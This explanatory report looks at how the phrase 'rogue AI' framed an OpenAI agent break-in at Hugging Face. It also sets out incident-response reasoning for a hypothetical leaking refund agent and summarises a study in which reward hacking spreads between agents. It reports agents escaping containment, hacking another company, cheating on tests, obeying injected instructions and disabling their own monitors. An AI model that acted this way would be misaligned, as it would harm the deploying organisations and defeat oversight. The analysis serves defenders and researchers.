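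OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit supports part of what Nguyen and colleagues say. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had worked to address "misaligned model activity", and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. This makes misalignment sound like an industry-wide research problem, a more promising defence than saying the agents went rogue. That description is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins of their own.

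News coverage of the suit mixed the two kinds of language. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI endangered the public "when its agents went rogue". The state had rejected that description, but the sentence still presents OpenAI as the one endangering the public. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) put the word in quotation marks and used "its" to tie the hack to the company. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) left "rogue" out of the headline, though its summary quotes "entirely foreseeable".

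Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued five AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that "escaped" and acted "without human control". It holds the companies responsible for all the incidents it cites, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. In August, when "rogue" was common in headlines, 15 states had already demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

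Officials and lawyers readily found a company to blame, but their job is to look for a defendant, so they are a poor guide to how everyone else understood the story. In *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, Douglas Wood, a retired lawyer, writes that "the AI did it" is no defence. He also thinks "going rogue" turns decisions about access and monitoring into a story about a machine's personality, and a casual reader may never learn about those decisions.

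### Does it exaggerate, or make warnings sound routine?

Plenty of examples support the complaint about exaggeration. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces a new wave of "extinction" panic to the July reports of a rogue OpenAI model. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) collects some of the more excited reactions. A policy analyst saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages, and a member of Congress wrote that the agents had picked a leader and used "kamikaze" tactics.

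Higgins makes the opposite mistake. He writes that the agents were told to coordinate with one another, but OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. He also puts "hacking" in quotation marks, though the word accurately describes breaking into another company's servers. Archer (2026) makes a more careful distinction in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, whose subtitle adds that the systems "still pose risks".

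The catastrophic sense of the phrase also has critics. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary published in February by the research institute Human-IST, reports that they found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and ideas of AI as human-like. This is a fair warning about the quality of the literature, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary, and the review came out before the July break-in.

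A safety researcher has the opposite reason to worry. If newspapers use "rogue AI" for a lost syllabus, a deleted inbox and an attack on another company, readers may not take the term seriously when somebody uses it for the end of humanity. David Krueger's article in Fortune uses "rogue AI" for a deleted inbox, so he has to call the danger he most wants to prevent "superintelligent rogue AI".

Exaggeration should make people more afraid of a small incident when they read about it, while overuse should gradually make them less afraid of a large one. If both are happening at once, average public worry might hardly change.

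Opinion polls can't show whether "going rogue" informs or misleads the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing it (33%), and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll did not compare wordings, so it can't show whether the word "rogue" increased or eased these concerns.

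YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals gives no sign that they were tiring of the warnings. But both groups had seen three years of new products, accidents and political arguments about AI, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one phrase.

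### What experiments have found

Only an experiment can separate the effect of a word from the effect of the event it describes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran one that comes fairly close. Between January and May 2026 they recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiment had three steps:

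1. Participants answered questions about AI. For example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the participant ranks the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible.
2. They read seven or eight pages of news articles and other published material, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of them read a version with human-like wording and half a version without it. In one version, language models "behave in ways" that established theories say they shouldn't. In the other, they "exhibit patterns" that challenge the theories.
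3. They answered a second set of questions on the same topics.

The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815. Of these, 366 read human-like wording and 352 read plain wording. The other 97 read articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI, to let the researchers check whether reading anything changes people's minds in a single sitting.

The paper reports its results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the reading had an effect and that it had none. They measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

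| Opinion | Human-like against plain wording, both technologies | The same, language models only | After reading the catastrophic warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the developer or deployer is | Evidence of little or no effect | Evidence of little or no effect | Evidence of little or no change |
| How responsible the AI itself is | Evidence of little or no effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
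| Whether people may lose control of AI | Evidence of little or no effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Evidence of little or no effect | Evidence of little or no effect | Less confident |
| Whether AI is good for society | Evidence of little or no effect | Evidence of little or no effect | More negative |

The clearest effect by far was that of the catastrophic articles on opinions of whether AI is good for society. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. For confidence in safety testing the figure was 37, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and this part had no comparison group. The later questions alone may have produced gloomier answers. This problem does not affect the comparison of human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same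 questions.

Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says probably matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms. They cite two recent studies that also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products. These findings weaken the stronger claims about blame. If a few human-like verbs made readers forget the developer, the effect would probably have appeared in the ranking of responsibility.

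The experiment did not test the phrase "rogue AI", so its results don't show whether the phrase misleads people. The participants read neutral explanations of a technology, and "behave" is much milder than "rogue". They did not read about a real incident involving a named company, and the researchers did not ask whether they supported new laws. For language models, which run the agents that people call rogue, the results on the AI's own responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also say that an effect could be too small to detect with 815 people, or could build up over months of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that warns about companies blaming their "agent", also says that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies.

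No one seems to have published an experiment on the phrase itself, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could give people the same report of the PocketOS deletion with "rogue agent", "faulty agent" or "agent with too much access" in the headline, and ask who should pay for the damage. To test whether overuse weakens the word's effect, they could show one group several small "rogue AI" stories before a serious warning and another group only the warning.

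### The case for the phrase

Without that evidence, the phrase deserves some credit. People understand it at once, and it conveys the most surprising fact about the July break-in, that nobody had ordered it. "Cyberattack" suggests a criminal. "Misaligned" needs a sentence of explanation, and "SI control incident", which became "rogue" in SecurityWeek's headline, needs a much longer one.

This advantage depends on people using "rogue" only when nobody ordered the AI to do what it did. Many security companies also call an agent rogue when it is following the orders of an attacker who hijacked it. Readers also can't tell from the phrase "going rogue" whose AI it was, what it did or why.

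### One headline, rewritten three ways

The Straits Times' report on the lawsuit links to an earlier story whose web address, without hyphens, reads "openai says ai models went rogue during testing triggering unprecedented breach at startup". The wording omits whose models they were and the startup's name, and "triggering" is vague about what the models did. It also attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI, although the company's statement did not use it.

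Wood advises readers who see such a headline to ask who gave the AI its objective, tools, access and authority. A headline can't answer all of that, but it has room for the actor, the action and one known cause:

| Headline | Cause it names | When the evidence was public |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in OpenAI's test lets its AI agents online, where they hack Hugging Face | Weak containment | 21 July |
| Unprompted, OpenAI's AI agents hack Hugging Face to cheat on a test | Reward hacking | 21 July, with much more detail on 26 August |
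| OpenAI restarts test after security alarm, then its AI agents hack Hugging Face | A decision by staff | 26 August |

All three are about as long as the original. An editor who cares most about security might choose the one about the flaw, and a prosecutor would prefer the one about the restart. The word "unprompted" keeps the useful part of the meaning of "rogue", which is that OpenAI did not send the agents. Without it, "OpenAI's AI agents hack Hugging Face" could sound as if the company had sent them, and the state's phrase "OpenAI's attack" has the same problem.

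The cause is the riskiest detail to include in an early headline. A July headline saying that the agents broke in "to steal the answers" would have needed a correction in August, when the outside investigators identified a different main motive. The phrase "to cheat on a test" was true in both months.

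## When the cause of an agent's harmful action matters to defenders

Suppose an agent that handles refunds for an online shop starts copying 40,000 customer records to a server that nobody at the shop recognises. The engineer on duty would get the same alarm whether the agent took a shortcut that nobody wanted, the agent followed instructions that an attacker hid in a refund request, somebody entered the wrong address in its settings, or a dishonest employee asked it for the records.

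### The first hour

Trend Micro's three types of rogue AI and OWASP's ASI10 both put several of these causes under one heading, which is sensible for the first hour of a response. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that a company be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. In that hour, staff restrict access and block inputs they know cause harm. Over the next day, they look for related cases and widen the blocks. Repairs to the model and the systems around it can take days or weeks.

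Defenders who wait to learn the cause of an agent's harmful action could wait a long time. Microsoft warns that harmful behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's words and the documents the system retrieved. Investigators may narrow these down without tracing the behaviour to one defect.

The engineer may not know that an agent was involved. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security advice, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals and found that more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. One reason is that agents often work through shared accounts or inherit a person's permissions. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

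Several ordinary defences help whatever the cause. If the refund agent could open only the record of the customer it was dealing with, it could not have copied 40,000 records. A log that the agent cannot edit records what was copied and when, and a shutdown that also cancels the agent's passwords stops the copying. Backups are less useful here than they were at PocketOS, because they can restore deleted records but cannot undo copying.

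Security advice is also similar for quite different incidents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the most useful lessons for defenders concern containment and forensics, not frontier AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers attackers who use AI agents to break into American government agencies and critical infrastructure. CISA says these tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets, but do not change their techniques. It still recommends prompt software updates, stronger logins and least privilege.

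A response plan that assumes there is an attacker can also leave staff without instructions when there isn't one. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) sets out standard steps for US agencies. According to RockCyber, a security consultancy, the incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity, so an agency whose own agent had leaked records by accident would have to adapt it.

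Engineers who protect industrial equipment have had a similar argument. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* criticises people in insurance and medical devices who assume that unintentional incidents are not cyber incidents. It cites a 2008 power cut in Florida that followed an operator's unexplained actions and affected about three million people. A register limited to attacks would have left out this incident.

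### One leak, four causes

By Tuesday afternoon the copying has stopped, and the shop has to decide whether to turn the agent back on. That depends on which of these things happened:

- Misalignment: the shop's database kept timing out, so the agent uploaded the records to a free outside service that could sort them faster. Nobody had suggested this.
- Compromised agent: a refund request contained hidden text telling the agent to send the customer list to that address.
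- Misconfigured deployment: the agent makes a nightly backup, and the address in its settings belongs to a supplier that the shop stopped using in March.
- Malicious use: an employee with a valid login told the agent to copy the records, and planned to sell them.

| Cause | Evidence to look for | Who else is exposed | Lasting repair | Whom to notify, besides customers and any privacy regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
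| Misalignment | The task did not call for the upload, and nothing the agent read suggested it. The agent sometimes does it again in a safe copy of the system. | Other companies that give the same model similar work | The developer retrains and retests the model. The shop requires approval for uploads. | The model's developer and the owner of the outside service |
| Compromised agent | A planted instruction, a tampered component or an unfamiliar login appears shortly before the copying. | Anyone whose agents read the same material or use the same component | Remove the source, replace stolen passwords and limit what the agent can do after reading outside text. | Police or the national cyber agency, and whoever supplied the tampered material |
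| Misconfigured deployment | The old address is in the settings, and the change history shows who entered it and when. | Other agents that staff set up from the same template | Correct the template and check addresses before an agent goes live. | The old supplier, with a request to delete the records, and the installer if it was an outside firm |
| Malicious use | Somebody's account sent a direct request for the records. | Every other system that the account can reach | Withdraw the access and require a second person for bulk copying. | Police, and the AI provider if the account is with them |

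The rows can overlap. In all four versions, the refund agent had access to far more records than it needed, which is a misconfiguration even when something else set off the copying.

Misalignment is the hardest of the four to establish, because part of the evidence for it is that investigators found no other cause. A hidden instruction could still be in a document they have not opened. Repeating the task helps only a little, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. If it takes the harmful shortcut once in 200 attempts, there is a 95% chance that the shortcut won't appear in ten repeats. Microsoft therefore recommends sustained testing under varied conditions, and continued monitoring after each stage of a repair.

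Investigators also need records from before the incident. To protect users' privacy, many AI systems keep few logs, so a company has to decide in advance how much to keep. Microsoft (2026) says that without some structure, separate signals do not add up to a coherent account of what happened.

If the shop misdiagnoses the leak, it can happen again. Suppose the agent was looking for a faster way to sort records, but the shop blames an attacker, deletes a suspicious refund request and changes its passwords. The next time the database is slow, the agent may upload the records again, perhaps to a different service. If the shop instead blames the model and replaces it but leaves hidden instructions in the queue, the new agent may obey them.

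The cause can affect containment too. If an attacker stole the agent's password, stopping the agent leaves the attacker logged in. If the fault is in a settings template, a replacement agent will also send the next night's backup to the old supplier.

Only a model's developer can make some repairs. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks than during short ones. It trained them to remember better, and they stayed aligned for longer. It also turned real failures into tests, and found that models which improved on these tests behaved more safely in use. A retailer cannot retrain somebody else's model, so it has to report the problem and restrict the agent in the meantime. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced both stricter alignment requirements for its models and more isolated test environments.

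The customers should hear about the leak in every version, because their details are on somebody else's server. European data protection law, for example, covers accidental disclosure as well as theft. It is less clear who should hear about misalignment when no personal data is involved. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that outside researchers found on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly. It then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

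An event like that can end up as no one's responsibility if the security team sees no stolen data and the safety team sees no dangerous capability. In November, NIST still listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

### When a hundred agents share a flaw

The cause also affects how many agents are likely to fail together. Suppose the shop now runs 100 agents and we compare two risks. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of how often real agents fail.

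In one case, attackers try each of 100 agents separately, and each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised. The outcomes are independent, so compromising one agent doesn't make compromising another more likely. The expected number of compromised agents is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The probability that exactly *k* agents are compromised is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of 100.

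In the other case, all 100 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the model makes them all fail. Otherwise, none of them fail. The expected number of failures is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0, which is also 1.

| Outcome | Separate compromises | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| No agent fails | 37% | 99% |
| Exactly one fails | 37% | 0% |
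| Six or more fail | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| All 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

A company that plans for the average would prepare for one failure in either case. One on-call engineer can probably handle one failure, and perhaps three or four, but not 100 agents copying records at once. The shared flaw is also harder to notice beforehand, because 99 out of 100 companies in that position would see no failures and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that their agents were safer than average.

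If the shop splits its 100 agents equally between two models, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that makes all its agents fail, the expected number of failures is still one. The chance that all 100 fail drops from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance that at least 50 fail rises from 1% to about 2%. The split is worthwhile if the shop could survive losing half its agents for a day but not all of them. But similar training may have given both models the same flaw, so adding the second model may protect the shop less than it would if the flaws were independent.

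Attacks can also share a cause. A hundred agents might read the same poisoned document, or an attacker might steal an administrator's password that controls all of them. Misalignment can also appear as separate, unrelated failures, such as an occasional bad shortcut. If ten agents fail on the same night, coincidence is a very poor explanation under the first set of assumptions, and staff should look for something the ten have in common, such as a document, a password, a setting or the model.

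### Misconduct that spreads between agents

The cause of an agent's harmful action might also be another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, registered the plans in advance and used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

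Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Under the instructions, agents could not bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they could not finish. Honest agents failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

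When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. No attacker had changed these agents, and their instructions still prohibited cheating.

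A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. A manager who wrote such a sentence would probably see it as describing the process, but some of the agents seem to have treated it as permission. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a careless instruction from misalignment.

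Catching the cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated too, because the code still contained a method that worked. This matters for the refund agent because shutting it down would leave its notes in any shared memory, perhaps including a note that the outside service sorted the records quickly. Vaid has not tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread.

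Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the automatic check had already accepted it.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest ones, and every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after three rounds.

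How long the habit lasts is less clear. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting an agent with a clean conversation therefore looks worthwhile, although it may not be enough if the shared record stays the same.

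The experiments used coding tasks with a deliberately broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Writing code to satisfy a bad test is much less serious than uploading customers' details. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% figure is therefore a poor guide to what any particular company's agents would do. But the experiments show that many agents can break the same rule at the same time without an intruder, much as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July.

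### What the incident counts include

It is hard to tell how common these causes are from the published counts, because they measure different things. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a public timeline, includes reported incidents in which agents "escaped their sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorization". The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) describes a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 65% of whom reported at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the previous year.

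Hackmageddon counts only reported events. The survey counts respondents, so a company with one incident adds as much to the total as a company with fifty. The survey can also include incidents that never became public. The alliance's announcement lists consequences (data exposure for 61%, disruption for 43% and financial losses for 35%) but not causes. Every incident that respondents reported had a material effect on the business, so the survey probably left out many near-misses. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

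If all four versions of the shop's leak happened in one year and became public, Hackmageddon's timeline would list two or three of them. Its rule covers the misaligned agent, and probably the hijacked one, since it exceeded its mandate. The backup to an old supplier is doubtful because the agent followed its settings, and the dishonest employee's agent wouldn't count because it did what it was told. The survey would record the shop as one affected respondent. Under the US agencies' definition, only the misaligned upload would be an SI control incident, because an attacker, a setting or an employee had directed the agent in the other three.

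Small changes in a survey's wording also matter. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* reports on another survey by the same alliance, which Zenity, a security company, commissioned. Of its 445 respondents, all professionals, 47% had experienced "a security incident involving an AI agent" in the past year. The gap between 65% and 47% could come from the narrower phrase "security incident" or from a different group of respondents, so it does not show that agents became safer or more dangerous. In the second survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, which is more than the 47% who reported an incident, so some organisations may not regard exceeding permissions as a security incident.

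Databases built from news stories can count one event twice or several events as one. The OECD's incident monitor includes the Hugging Face break-in in both *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), from 31 July, and *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), from 10 August. The second entry also combines incidents at four companies.

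Even an accurate count of rogue AI incidents would combine problems that need different fixes. In *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, Simonnet finds that one case from the summer's tests was a real escape through an unknown software flaw, while two others involved internet access that somebody had left open. If the count doubled next year, models might have become more inclined to break out, more companies might have installed agents badly, or journalists might have started looking for incidents.

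### A record in two parts

A company can respond quickly without guessing at the cause if it keeps a record in two parts. Staff write a neutral description of the event at once. They add the cause later, say how confident they are and give their evidence. For the shop, the record might look like this:

| Time | Part | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:40 | Event | Between 02:10 and 02:31 the refund agent copied 40,212 customer records to an outside server that is not on the shop's approved list. Staff stopped the agent and cancelled its passwords at 02:31. Cause unknown. |
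| Tuesday, 16:00 | Cause | Compromised agent, moderate confidence (about 60%). A refund request contains hidden instructions, but staff have not confirmed that the agent read it before the copying began. |
| Friday, 11:00 | Cause | Compromised agent, high confidence (about 95%). The log shows that the agent opened the request at 02:08. Excessive access also contributed (almost certain), because the agent could read every customer's record. |

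"Copied" is accurate whichever of the four causes applies. "Stole" implies a thief, and "went rogue" suggests that nobody told the agent to do it, which turns out to be wrong in this example. The first entry should also avoid "unauthorised", which is as ambiguous here as it was at PocketOS. The description should include the model's name and version, the account it used and the exact times, so investigators can match the event to other reports and avoid counting it twice.

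Each cause needs its own confidence level because both causes in Friday's entry can be true at once. The shop therefore has to remove the hidden text and restrict the agent's access. Tuesday's estimate should stay in the record after Friday's replaces it, so that people can check whether the company tends to settle too early on the explanation that suits it, such as a customer's mistake or a mysterious fault in someone else's model.

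This approach fits Microsoft's advice to tell people what the company knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each. OpenAI could have used it in its first statement about Hugging Face, then revised its explanation of the agents' motive without changing its account of the break-in.

The cause of some incidents may never be known with confidence. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not determined whether agents that weakened its monitoring were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight. Recording the cause as "undetermined" in such a case is useful because the people responsible for repairs then know to prepare for both possibilities.

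In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to strengthen containment before they restart an agent, and to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. The first part of the record is enough to begin those conversations, so the shop can send it to its customers and the owner of the outside server on Tuesday morning. If the cause later turns out to be the model, the shop can send the second part to the developer, who may have other customers with agents doing the same job.
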